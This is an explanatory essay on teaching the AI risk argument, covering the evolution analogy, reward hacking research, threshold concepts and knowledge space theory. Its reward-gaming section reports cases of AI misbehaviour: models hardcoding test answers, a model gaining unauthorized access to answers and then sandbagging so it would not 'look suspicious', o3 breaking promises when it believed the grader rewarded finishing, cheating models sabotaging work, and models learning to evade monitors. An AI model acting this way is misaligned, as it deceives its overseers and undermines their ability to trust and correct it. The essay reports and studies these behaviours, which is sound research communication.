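The analogy still mostly works as a proof of possibility. Humans show that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with different aims, and the fact that evolution works through genes doesn't change this. They don't show that training a neural network can do the same, but experiments can settle that more directly. In a well-known experiment from 2022, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it still did so when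 the researchers put the coin somewhere else.

Using the analogy to estimate how often such mismatches occur is much harder to defend. Evolution has produced only one species capable of inventing contraception, so the sample size is one. After one mismatch in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every frequency between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, gives a probability of 2/3 that the next case will also be a mismatch. Someone who started out thinking mismatches were rare would get a much lower figure. The rule also doesn't account for people having chosen this case because it contains a mismatch. It is also unclear how bad the mismatch is. There are over eight billion humans, and most parents care intensely about the children who carry their genes, yet birth rates in most rich countries are too low to replace the population.

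Pope's point about oversight is also strongest here. Developers can test an agent on blue doors and, if it runs to a red curtain, train it further, whereas nobody tested early humans with condoms and then changed the selection pressures. Defenders of the analogy can answer that this works only for differences the developers think of testing and can see in the system's behaviour. Selection also corrects, though very slowly. If people who want many children keep having more of them, that desire should spread, provided it is partly genetic. For AI, the important question is whether correction comes before the system can do serious harm, and human evolution provides no estimate of that.

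### What the sugar example explains

The analogy is most useful for explaining how learned aims go wrong, but the favourite examples can also be challenged. Pope argues that people love ice cream because they grew up with it, not because a trained mind entered a new environment. A child today eats ice cream, enjoys it and learns to want more, whereas our ancestors grew up without it and learned to want other things. In machine learning terms, these are two training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that the results differ. Developers also choose the data they train their systems on.

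A defender can reply that the built-in pleasure in sweetness didn't change between the two runs. Genes fixed it when sweetness was a sign of energy, and it now leads people to buy sucralose. This is a good reply, but it changes what the analogy is about. In AI, the closest equivalent to a built-in pleasure is the reward that developers specify, so the sugar example becomes a warning about badly chosen rewards, which is again a problem of outer alignment.

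AI training can be compared more directly with learning in a single human lifetime than with genetic evolution. People pursue their goals largely because the brain rewards them along the way. Someone may take up the violin for praise and end up caring about music, even when nobody is listening. That person's aim now differs from the original reward, but most people would welcome the result. The comparison supports the claim that learned aims can differ from rewards, but not the claim that they'll be alien or dangerous.

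Part of the mechanism carries over in a precise form. The Price equation, from evolutionary theory, relates the change in how common a trait is to how strongly the trait goes together with reproductive success. In its simplest form it is

ΔT = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where T is the average level of the trait, z is the trait in an individual, w is the number of copies that individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance. To apply it to a language model, suppose half of the model's answers contain a joke. If an update makes answers with jokes 20 percent more likely and the others 20 percent less likely, the covariance is 0.1 and jokes rise from 50 to 60 percent of answers. The score needn't mention jokes. It is enough that the answers containing them were more often correct.

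*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation first in a toy model and then on small language models. The toy model's scoring rule does not depend on the trait. The experimenters kept that rule fixed and varied how strongly the trait went with good answers and how common it was at the start. Changing these altered how the trait rose or fell. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread. These results partly support both sides. Aims and habits that nobody rewarded can spread by accompanying rewarded ones, but they have to be present already, and a language model starts from human writing rather than random mutation.

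### What a listener needs to know about evolution

Someone explaining AI risk may use evolution as an analogy because it seems familiar, but the listener first has to understand that selection works without purpose. Otherwise "evolution made us to have children" sounds like a claim about somebody's intentions, and a sensible listener will object that evolution never wanted anything, so nobody has disobeyed it. The objection is correct, but it doesn't undermine the analogy, which requires only that the process tends to increase some measure.

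The listener also needs to understand fitness at the level of genes. Many people think evolution works for the good of the species, so contraception may look to them like a success that prevents overpopulation, not a mismatch that needs explaining. Others think fitness means health and long life, which having few children doesn't harm either. Another mistake is to think that organisms change because they need to. Someone who believes this may also expect training to supply whatever is needed.

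These mistakes are common even after teaching. In a 1990 study, Beth Bishop and Charles Anderson tested 110 American college students in a biology course for non-specialists, who had already studied biology for an average of 1.9 years. Most thought that a species changes because it needs to and that all its members change gradually together. They gave no role to differences in who reproduced. Students who had previously taken more biology did no better, and neither did those who believed that evolution had happened. One old study of one course can't show how common these mistakes are in the general public, but T. Ryan Gregory's 2009 review of the research describes the same mistakes among school pupils, undergraduates and science teachers.

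Because belief in evolution is not linked to understanding it, acceptance is a poor sign that the analogy will work. Rejection is a separate obstacle. In a Gallup poll of about 1,000 American adults in May 2024, 37 percent said God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. Rejection is more common in some religious groups. In a 2013 Pew survey of nearly 2,000 adults, 64 percent of white evangelical Protestants said humans had existed in their present form since the beginning. Many of these people may understand the analogy but reject it because they believe the event it describes never took place.

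Another 34 percent in the Gallup poll said that humans evolved with God's guidance. They accept evolution but may think God intended people to care about more than reproduction, in which case people turned out as planned. Dog breeding may be a better example for both groups, since neither disputes that it happens. Breeders selected retrievers for bringing back shot birds and ended up with dogs that are eager to fetch tennis balls.

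### Reward gaming

A listener can also reach the premise about unintended aims without biology, by looking at what AI systems do in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to capture. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* includes examples of models that write the expected test answers into a program and models that play down problems in their work. Anthropic has described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

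*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, such as a measure that could be raised without doing the task or a model grading itself. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

Such cases also bear on Pope's point that developers can watch and correct models. Correction can backfire, but developers have options that natural selection lacks. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that a model penalized for the cheating an automated monitor catches can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of settings, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheating that the monitors couldn't detect.

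A system can game a score without aiming for high scores. A dog that begs at the table has learned what works without any idea of what its owner is thinking. A reward-seeker, by contrast, acts on its idea of what the grader will score highly. That could make it harder to correct, because it will behave well wherever it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

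A model that seeks reward and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

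They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The choice of quotation marks makes no difference to whether code works. If each copy adopts whichever style it thinks the grader likes, the model is following the grader. The size of the effect is

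gap = R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

where R is the share of programs written mostly with double quotation marks.

The design requires the grader and users to have conflicting preferences. In early trials, the researchers gave models documents about only one party, and the models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The documents also never described AI models adopting the preferred style, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct party each time.

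They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the versions increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Behaviour changed comparatively little during the run when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law. Training apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

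The most worrying test involved honesty. The model had promised a supervisor something, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

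The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents hadn't made a truthful model dishonest. They showed that its honesty depended on whether it thought being honest would benefit it. Højmark and colleagues also measured gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and versions of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

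These results come from particular coding tasks and from versions of o3 that never had the safety training a released model gets, and they may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, but nobody has shown which difference matters.

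One candidate comes from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe mathematically which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If there are ten equally common kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward, but if there are 1,000 kinds, it has only ten. Working out what the grader wants can earn a reward on all 10,000 tasks in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start. If the prediction is right, it creates a problem for developers,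 because varied training is also the usual remedy for mistakes such as an agent confusing doors with red things.

### What evidence of reward-seeking leaves out

In one respect, reward-seeking is the opposite of what the evolution analogy suggests, because a reward-seeker pursues the measure that training favoured, whereas humans mostly ignore the one that selection favoured. Its human counterpart would be a man who donates sperm at every clinic that accepts him, to have as many descendants as possible. A reward-seeker's aim differs from the intended one because the measure itself differs from what the developers wanted. The o3 results therefore support the premise that trained aims may differ from intended ones, but they don't confirm that AI systems will come to want something unrelated to their scores.

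Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. The second kind of model would have no reason to behave well once graders lost their power over it.

It is also unclear how consistently learning to cheat leads to wider misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes the mixed evidence. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat in real coding environments also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious people in tests. When the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models, they reliably learned to cheat but showed the wider misconduct inconsistently.

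Someone who knows only these experiments may reasonably see a quality problem, like a contractor who does only the work the inspector checks. To see a danger to humanity, they also need the concept of instrumental convergence, which implies that a capable enough system pursuing high scores would have a reason to take control of the grading and stop anyone from taking it back.

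## Threshold concepts and what they would predict

In education research, a threshold concept is an idea that changes how a learner sees a whole subject once they grasp it. Instrumental convergence might be one, or it might only add one more fact to what a listener knows about AI. If the ideas behind the AI risk argument are threshold concepts, a definition will rarely be enough to teach them, and listeners will misunderstand them in ways that teachers of other subjects have already described.

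### Opportunity cost and the five traits

Meyer and Land introduced the idea of threshold concepts in *Threshold Concepts and Troublesome Knowledge* (2003), as part of a British research project on university teaching. They drew on interviews with economics lecturers and conversations with teachers of other subjects. One of their main examples is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up. Someone who lives in a flat they own and could let for £1,000 a month gives up that rent, though they may think living there costs them nothing. A student who has grasped this starts to ask what any choice rules out.

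Meyer and Land distinguish threshold concepts from core concepts, which students need but which don't change their view of the subject. In physics, they count gravity as a threshold concept and the centre of gravity as a core concept. They give threshold concepts five likely traits:

- **Transformative.** The concept changes how learners see the subject, and sometimes how they see themselves.
- **Probably irreversible.** Learners are unlikely to forget it, and could unlearn it only with considerable effort.
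- **Integrative.** It reveals connections between things that seemed unrelated.
- **Often bounded.** It applies within a limited area, and may mark the border between two disciplines. Students of cultural studies, for instance, have to give up the division between high and popular culture, which would undermine English literature as a subject.
- **Potentially troublesome.** Learners may find it difficult, counter-intuitive or foreign to their way of thinking. Many physics students struggle to accept that the forces on a car moving at a steady speed add up to zero.

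Even opportunity cost may not have all five characteristics, since Meyer and Land concede that it may not be integrative. They report that a colleague suggested general equilibrium instead, which is the idea that changes in one part of an economy set off responses in others. For example, non-economists tend to think that when parents compete for good schools, one child's gain is another's loss. An economist also expects schools to respond to the demand and pupils to influence each other, which makes the outcome much harder to predict.

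### Between not knowing and knowing

Learners often spend some time between not understanding a concept and understanding it, a state Meyer and Land call liminality, from the Latin for "threshold". Land, Rattray and Vivian, in *Learning in the Liminal Space*, quote a student who understood a concept for about ten seconds and then lost it. They admit that researchers have left this state rather ill-defined. Land, Meyer and Baillie (2010), in *Threshold Concepts and Transformational Learning*, describe three stages, which learners may move back and forth between. A troublesome idea first unsettles what the learner believed. The learner then fits the new idea in and discards old ones, and finally comes to see and talk about the subject differently.

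People in the in-between state may imitate understanding. Meyer and Land cite an econometrician's complaint that most students pass introductory statistics by remembering how to calculate a variance and test a hypothesis, without understanding the basic logic, which is to think of their sample as one of many they might have drawn.

*Assessment of economic threshold concepts in higher education* (Tang, 2019) looked for a link between economics students' grades and their ability to apply threshold concepts to real life. Tang expected a strong link, but the interviews showed none. Imitation would explain this, but interviews and exams may also test different skills.

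### Four AI risk concepts against the traits

No published study seems to have tested whether the concepts behind the AI risk argument are threshold concepts. The table is the author's own application of Meyer and Land's traits and is not based on data from learners.

| Concept | Transformative | Probably irreversible | Integrative | Often bounded | Potentially troublesome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
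| Optimization | Yes: a flaw in a measure becomes something a search will find | Probably | Yes: connects AI training, natural selection and exam drilling | Hardly: many fields use it | Somewhat: it sounds like "making things better" |
| Expected utility | Partly: it formalizes the everyday weighing of odds | Doubtful: people who know the rule still break it | Yes: connects insurance, betting and medical decisions | Yes: it covers choices, not where aims come from | Yes: putting numbers on outcomes feels alien to many |
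| Instrumental convergence | Yes: an AI without malice or fear can be dangerous | Doubtful: a survival instinct is an easy picture to fall back on | Yes: connects self-protection, money and computing power | Yes: it covers only systems that plan | Yes, for many adults |
| Evolution analogy | Partly: learned aims needn't match the training score | Doubtful: talk of evolution's purposes tends to return | Yes: connects contraception, sweeteners and AI training | Yes: it weakens where training differs from selection | Yes: selection without purpose is hard to picture |

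Land, Meyer and Baillie list evolution as a typical threshold concept in biology, which gives the last row some support. But the analogy also requires applying natural selection to software, and a biologist may have understood natural selection for decades without doing that.

All four concepts meet the criteria fairly well, but so would many others. Compound interest, for example, changes how people see debt, is hard to forget, and connects pensions with credit cards. It also applies only to things that grow in proportion to their size, and most people get it wrong. Passing such an easy test gives little reason to think that the four concepts are special.

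### What audiences would do

If these background concepts are threshold concepts, many listeners will grasp them only in part. Davies and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The construction of frameworks* that economics learners develop "hybrid" conceptions that mix everyday and scholarly ideas. A listener with a hybrid conception of instrumental convergence might agree that an AI would resist shutdown to finish its work, then suggest that developers give it a calmer temperament. The same person might reason correctly about the concept and then incorrectly half an hour later.

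Listeners would also fall back on familiar ideas, such as the film robot that hates its makers or longs to be free. Meyer and Land cite the education researcher David Perkins, who observed that physics students learn the expected answers in class but return to their old intuitions outside it. Similarly, someone who correctly explained after a lecture why a dangerous AI needn't be malicious may read about a rude chatbot a week later and wonder whether machines are starting to hate us.

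Relapse is hard to reconcile with the claim that crossing a threshold is irreversible. If defenders of the theory explain every relapse by saying that the listener never crossed the threshold, no relapse can count as evidence against that claim. The word "probably" in the original wording left room for exceptions, but two years later, in *Threshold concepts and troublesome knowledge (2)*, Meyer and Land wrote of "irreversible conceptual transformation".

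Finally, some people would use the terms fluently without understanding them. Anyone who reads about AI risk online can soon use "instrumental convergence" correctly in a sentence. Familiar words, probably including "goal", are riskier because, as Land, Rattray and Vivian point out, a teacher and a learner can keep using the same word without noticing that they mean different things by it. A new case can expose the difference. For example, an AI whose only aim was to lose as many chess games as possible would have a reason to stay switched on, because it can't lose games while it's off. Someone who has learned only that ambitious machines protect themselves may say it wouldn't. People who accept the arguments are less likely to be tested this way, because we seldom ask those who agree with us to explain themselves.

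Ordinary learning would also produce half-understanding, relapse and parroting, but a threshold concept should produce a different pattern of change. Suppose researchers tested people on twenty cases about AI systems with different aims before a lesson on instrumental convergence, just after it, and six months later. If the concept is integrative and irreversible, a person's answers should improve on most cases at about the same time and stay better. If it is an ordinary concept, the answers should improve on a few cases at a time, and the gains should then fade.

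### How researchers find threshold concepts

Researchers rarely look for such a pattern and mostly rely on what people tell them. *Threshold concepts in health professions education research* (Liljedahl, Palmgren and McGrath, 2022) reviewed 59 articles, of which 26 mainly tried to identify threshold concepts. The 30 empirical articles relied chiefly on interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. Some researchers explained the theory to participants and then asked them for examples, so the researchers were almost certain to get some. Others asked about difficult ideas or crucial learning experiences, but an idea can be difficult without changing anyone's view of a subject.

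The results are inconsistent. Liljedahl and colleagues found little or no overlap between the concepts named in different studies, and they found no two studies in the same field that named similar ones. One team listed 13 threshold concepts in physiotherapy and later decided that only one qualified, a "client-centred approach and attitude". In occupational therapy, researchers judged only four of their ten threshold concepts to be troublesome. A study of professionalism among medical students found almost no sign of boundedness.

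In *Threshold concepts in medical education*, Jones and Hammond (2022) reviewed 36 papers and found that they, too, used the theory most often to name threshold concepts. Researchers haven't agreed how many of the traits a concept needs to qualify, according to *Pain science and practice as a 'threshold concept'*, a 2023 article on teaching physiotherapists. In *Operationalising a Threshold Concept in Economics*, Shanahan, Foster and Meyer tried using multiple-choice questions on opportunity cost, and noted that few others had attempted to measure whether students acquire threshold concepts.

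Experts are also poor sources of evidence about threshold concepts. Teachers told Meyer and Land that practitioners who crossed a threshold long ago struggle to see a student's difficulty with it, which sounds much like the curse of knowledge. In *Threshold Concepts in Neuroscience*, Sandrone and Alavian (2021) drew on their own experience and discussions with students to propose the biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological process or disease, as a threshold concept. They acknowledged a lack of strong empirical evidence that threshold concepts exist.

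### The critics

Rowbottom argues in *Demystifying threshold concepts* (2007) that better studies wouldn't help, because threshold concepts, as defined, can't be isolated empirically even in principle. Whether a concept is a threshold also depends on the learner. Omohundro's nephew easily accepted the step about the chess robot, while some adults objected to it furiously. If that step is a threshold for some people and obvious to others, nobody can identify the thresholds from the argument alone.

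Rowbottom also argues that tests measure abilities, and that concepts aren't abilities. A person may acquire a concept that an ability requires and still lack the ability. There may also be several ways to gain the same ability. A civil servant who has watched every department fight for a bigger budget, whatever its job, might predict that AI systems with different aims would all want more computers, without any general idea about goals. The question about losing at chess has the same limitation, because a right answer is evidence of understanding but doesn't show which concept produced it.

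O'Donnell's *A Critique of the Threshold Concept Hypothesis and an Application in Economics* (2010) finds the hypothesis open to "disturbingly elastic interpretation", doubts that it improves on existing approaches, and even rejects the treatment of opportunity cost as a threshold concept. Salwén goes further in a passage that Sandrone and Alavian quote: even if researchers solved the problems of definition and identified some threshold concepts, their scientific importance would be "limited if not nil". Part of the reason is that, as *Do We Need to Close the Door on Threshold Concepts?* (Brown, Whybrow and Finn, 2021) reports, nobody has specified what behaviour goes with each trait of a threshold concept. Without that, calling a concept transformative doesn't explain why a particular student is stuck.

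Brown and colleagues add that researchers have applied the label to things as different as "caring" and the polarity of brain recordings. They doubt that learning a concept such as hormone control could change who a medical student thinks they are. Their most important objection for AI risk is about the power teachers have when they decide which ideas count as gateways to a subject. They argue that this presents one body of knowledge as the only legitimate one, and may make the subject less accessible to some learners. Meyer and Land had already asked whose threshold concepts a curriculum would contain.

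The four concepts in the table come from published arguments for AI risk, so proponents in effect chose them. An economist who doubts those arguments could make a different list with general equilibrium at the top, reasoning that competitors, customers and governments will all respond as one company's AI becomes more capable. Each side could then regard the other as beginners who haven't learned the right concepts.

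### A useful idea with a loose definition

Defenders reply that the looseness is deliberate. Calduch and Rattray (2021), in *Revisiting postliminal variation in threshold concepts*, report that Land and others have argued that the idea is more useful as a flexible framework than as a set of criteria. Sandrone and Alavian note that most critics don't object to using the idea in teaching. Brown and colleagues want teachers to stop building courses around threshold concepts, but would keep the idea as a prompt for discussing where students get stuck, ideally with students identifying those places themselves.

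In *Unlocking expertise*, a 2025 study of simulated medical cases, students whose training focused on threshold concepts became better at managing clinical problems than students trained by another method. This result supports the teaching method more than the theory, because students may gain from concentrating on a few hard and important ideas even if those ideas aren't thresholds. A speaker on AI risk can do the same by finding out where listeners get stuck and spending more time there.

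### When the unconvinced look like failed learners

The theory is risky when a speaker uses it to explain disagreement. If understanding an argument transforms people, a listener who isn't transformed seems not to have understood it. Land, Meyer and Baillie mention learners who remain "defended" and don't want to give up their customary way of seeing things. Such people exist, but a speaker may be unable to tell them from listeners who have a good objection.

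Calduch and Rattray describe how teachers make this mistake. Many studies treat a threshold as either crossed or not, and recognize only one correct understanding beyond it. Teachers then classify students who reach an unexpected understanding as stuck. In one study, engineering students came away from lessons on social justice with seven conceptions of it, from charity to a tool for critical analysis, and Calduch and Rattray count all seven as crossing the threshold. They argue that unexpected interpretations can move a discipline forward, but they don't consider every interpretation acceptable. Where safety is at stake in medicine, for example, a teacher might have to insist on a particular understanding.

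A listener might likewise fully understand instrumental convergence and conclude that companies should avoid building systems with long-term aims, or that the thesis has little bearing on systems that work on one short task at a time. A speaker who expected alarm could mistake either conclusion for a failure to understand.

Being transformed by an idea also doesn't show that the idea is true. Meyer and Land's examples of concepts that can change a person's identity include parts of Marxist analysis. Some people have been changed this way by Marxism and others by free-market economics, and the two can't both be right about everything. A believer who remembers the moment when AI risk suddenly made sense still needs other evidence for the conclusion.

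Experiments have settled what forces act on a car moving at a steady speed, so a physics teacher can mark a student wrong for disagreeing. Nothing comparable has settled what aims future AI systems will have. A fair test of whether someone understands an argument for AI risk would therefore ask only about the argument's steps, and whoever marked the answers wouldn't know whether that person accepted the conclusion.

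## Knowledge spaces and a prerequisite map for the argument

To test people on the argument's steps, a researcher needs a list of the steps and what a person must know before each one. Some software for teaching school mathematics relies on such lists, using a mathematical framework called knowledge space theory.

### States instead of scores

Doignon and Falmagne began developing knowledge space theory in 1985 because they doubted that a single number could describe what a student knows. Two pupils can both score 60 percent even if one can't do fractions and the other can't read graphs. They need different lessons, but the score doesn't show which lessons each one needs. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) gives an overview of the theory.

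In the theory, an item is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients. Each such equation is an instance of the item, so memorizing one answer doesn't count as mastery. A student's knowledge state is the set of items they have mastered. Most sets of items never occur as states. For example, hardly anyone can solve simultaneous equations but not a single equation. One collection of 37 algebra items has about 137 billion subsets but only 4,615 states. Of these, 217 contain exactly 25 items, and a conventional test would presumably give students in any of those 217 states the same mark.

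The simplest way to specify which sets can occur is with a prerequisite relation. Item p is a prerequisite of item q if everyone who has mastered q has also mastered p. This describes learners, so it can hold without any logical connection between the items. If every school taught fractions before graphs, fractions could be a prerequisite of graphs even though a person could in principle learn graphs first.

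### A map with seven items

The table applies the theory to the AI risk argument. It is an illustration based on the concepts in earlier sections, not a measurement, and nobody has tested it on learners.

| Item | Direct prerequisites | What someone who has mastered it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | None | Predict what a search for high scores will select |
| Goal-directed agent | Optimization | Predict a system's behaviour from its aim, without assuming feelings |
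| Proxy failure | Optimization | Predict how a search will raise a score while defeating its purpose |
| Instrumental convergence | Goal-directed agent | Work out whether an AI with a given aim has a reason to keep running |
| Orthogonality | Goal-directed agent | Explain why a cleverer system needn't have better aims |
| Learned goals can differ from the training target | Goal-directed agent, proxy failure | Name several goals that would earn the same training score |
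| Full argument | The previous three items | Put the steps together and say which one a given objection denies |

Someone could dispute any of these links. For example, parents who distrust exam results understand part of proxy failure without knowing about optimization, but the proxy failure item also requires predicting how a search will exploit the flaw in the proxy.

Seven items have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, but only 16 satisfy the prerequisites. One is the empty set, for a person who has mastered none of the items. Two contain optimization but not goal-directed agent, one with proxy failure and one without. Four contain optimization and goal-directed agent but not proxy failure, since instrumental convergence and orthogonality can each be present or absent. The other nine contain all of the first three items. Eight of these leave out the seventh item and contain any combination of the middle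 three, and the last is the complete set.

A person could study the items in 5,040 orders, but only 18 of them put every item after its prerequisites. Optimization has to come first and the full argument last. If goal-directed agent comes second, the four items between it and the full argument have 24 possible orders, and half of these, 12, put proxy failure before learned goals. If proxy failure comes second, goal-directed agent has to come third, and the remaining three can come in any order, which gives six more.

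### Two assumptions about learning

Doignon and Falmagne call a collection of states a learning space if it satisfies two axioms. Under the first, learning smoothness, a student who knows only part of what another student knows can catch up by mastering one item at a time, which rules out ideas that people can learn only as a package. Under the second, learning consistency, knowing more never prevents anyone from learning something new. If a student is ready for orthogonality, then anyone who knows everything that student knows and more is also ready for it or has already mastered it.

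The seven-item map satisfies both axioms, but real listeners might not. A psychologist who has spent a career treating goals as mental states may find the thin concept of an aim harder to learn than a teenager does, which would violate the second axiom. A knowledge state also leaves out misconceptions. Someone who thinks an AI would resist shutdown out of fear and someone who has never considered the question both lack the item, but a teacher would have to start in a different place with each of them.

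### What a person is ready to learn

The outer fringe of a state K is the set of items that a person in that state could master next:

outer fringe of K = {q not in K : K together with q is also a state}.

Two listeners might both know optimization and goal-directed agent. The first also knows proxy failure, so this listener's outer fringe contains instrumental convergence, orthogonality and learned goals. The second knows instrumental convergence instead, and has an outer fringe of proxy failure and orthogonality. Both would score three out of seven, but the second could not follow a speaker who went straight to learned goals.

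A state also has an inner fringe, made up of each item that could be removed to leave another state. These are the most advanced things a person knows, and for the second listener the only one is instrumental convergence. By Doignon and Falmagne's fringe theorem, the inner and outer fringes together identify the state in any learning space. A teacher can therefore replace a list of several hundred mastered items with two much shorter lists without losing any information.

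### Finding the state in algebra

The best-known application is ALEKS, a tutoring program that four to five million students use each year. Its beginning algebra course has about 650 items and many millions of knowledge states, and Doignon and Falmagne report that ALEKS can identify a student's state in 25 to 35 questions.

A few questions can be enough because each answer gives information about many items. The program starts with a probability for every state and picks an item that the student seems about 50 percent likely to have mastered. A right answer raises the probability of every state that contains the item, and a wrong answer lowers it. The program then picks the next item in the same way. On the seven-item map, someone who answers correctly about instrumental convergence presumably also knows what a goal-directed agent is, so the program doesn't need to ask about that. If nobody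 ever made a careless mistake or a lucky guess, five questions would always be enough to find the student's state.

In large courses, ALEKS narrows down a student's knowledge state without quite identifying it. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), by Uzun, Doble and two colleagues at the company that runs ALEKS, describes a placement test with 314 items and about 10²³ states. If all the states were equally likely, reaching a single one could take 77 questions, even if each question halved the number remaining. ALEKS stops at 30 because students won't sit through more, and it classed about 17 percent of the items in this test as uncertain. To check how it had classed the rest, it gave each student one extra randomly chosen problem that didn't affect the result. Students got 84 percent of these right when ALEKS had classed the item as known, and 10 percent when it had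 classed the item as unknown.

The outer fringe also seems to be a fair guide to what students can learn next. Doignon and Falmagne report a median success rate of 93 percent for items chosen from it in elementary school mathematics. In later data from Uzun and Doble, students succeeded in 81 percent of attempts at such items in sixth-grade mathematics, 84 percent in first-year algebra and 94 percent in college algebra. ALEKS offers students only items in their outer fringe, so these figures don't show how much worse they would have done with other items. The figures also come from people with a stake in the program, since Falmagne founded the ALEKS company with graduate students.

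ALEKS also has data on how well students remember what they have learned. When an item was among the most advanced things a student knew, the rate of correct answers fell to about 60 percent within ten weeks. When the student had mastered several layers of material above it, the rate was about 80 percent. Later learning may strengthen what it builds on, but basic items may also just be easier to remember. If the first explanation is right, a listener who learns about instrumental convergence and then uses it to follow the full argument should remember it better than one who stops there.

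### Two routes to the same idea

People can learn some concepts by several routes, which a simple order of prerequisites can't represent because it gives each item one fixed set of things to learn first. The computer scientist David Eppstein makes this point in *Learning Sequences* (2008) when describing the 2006 version of ALEKS.

A listener can learn that a system's learned goals may differ from its training target by thinking about evolution or by seeing how AI systems have gamed their rewards, and doesn't need both. Suppose we add two items to the map, "evolution analogy" and "reward gaming", each of which requires only "optimization". "Learned goals" still requires "goal-directed agent" and "proxy failure", but now also requires at least one of the two new items. The nine items have 512 subsets, of which 56 are knowledge states. A simple prerequisite order can't produce this collection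 of states, because it can't represent a requirement that either of two items can meet.

| Rule for reaching learned goals | States | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requires both new items | 46 | Leaves out ten states of people who used only one route |
| Requires at least one | 56 | Nothing, but no simple order can express the rule |
| Requires neither | 61 | Adds five states that nobody is in |

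Requiring evolution alone doesn't work either, because a listener who rejects evolution would have to go through a biology lesson they could have skipped. Every simple order fails because the items that any two of its states share must also form a state. Suppose one person reached learned goals through evolution alone and another through reward gaming alone. The items they share include learned goals but neither route to it, and no learner is in that state. Eppstein warns that a program limited to simple orders would have to allow such states anyway. It might then classify people as ready for a concept when they aren't.

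Knowledge spaces handle "either of these" by giving an item several complete lists of what a person might know on reaching it. Doignon and Falmagne call each list a clause. Here learned goals has two:

- optimization, goal-directed agent, proxy failure, evolution analogy, learned goals
- optimization, goal-directed agent, proxy failure, reward gaming, learned goals

A set of items is a state if, for every item in it, the set contains at least one of that item's clauses in full. In symbols, with σ(q) for the clauses of item q,

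K is a state ⇔ for every q in K, some C in σ(q) satisfies C ⊆ K.

The algebra course also needs clauses, because in a ten-item sample from it, students can learn to graph a line from its equation by two routes. Both routes include the same four basic skills, such as plotting a point. Students on one route then learn to graph integer functions, while those on the other learn to multiply binomials and simplify quotients with exponents.

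Alternative routes also explain why the fringe theorem uses two fringes. In a simple order, the inner fringe alone identifies a state. But suppose one person knows exactly what is in the first of the two clauses above, and another knows exactly what is in the second. They have the same inner fringe, which contains only learned goals. Their outer fringes differ, because one could learn about reward gaming next and the other could learn about evolution.

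### How people build real maps

The usual method begins by asking experienced teachers whether a student who has just failed item r is practically certain to fail item q too. If so, r is a prerequisite of q. Seven items give 42 such questions, but many of the answers follow from others. If people who fail "optimization" also fail "goal-directed agent", and people who fail "goal-directed agent" also fail "instrumental convergence", then people who fail "optimization" also fail "instrumental convergence", and the teachers don't need to be asked about that pair.

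To find alternative routes, the questioner asks whether a student who has failed two items, r and t, is practically certain to fail q. If so, q requires at least one of them. For m items, the number of useful questions about failing one or more items is m(2^(m−1) − 1), which is 441 for seven items and far too many to ask for 650. Teachers also answer the more complicated questions less reliably. Doignon and Falmagne describe using student data instead, with the answer taken as yes if nearly everyone who failed both r and t also failed q. In courses with several hundred items, this step removed 99 percent of the false states that remained after the simple questions.

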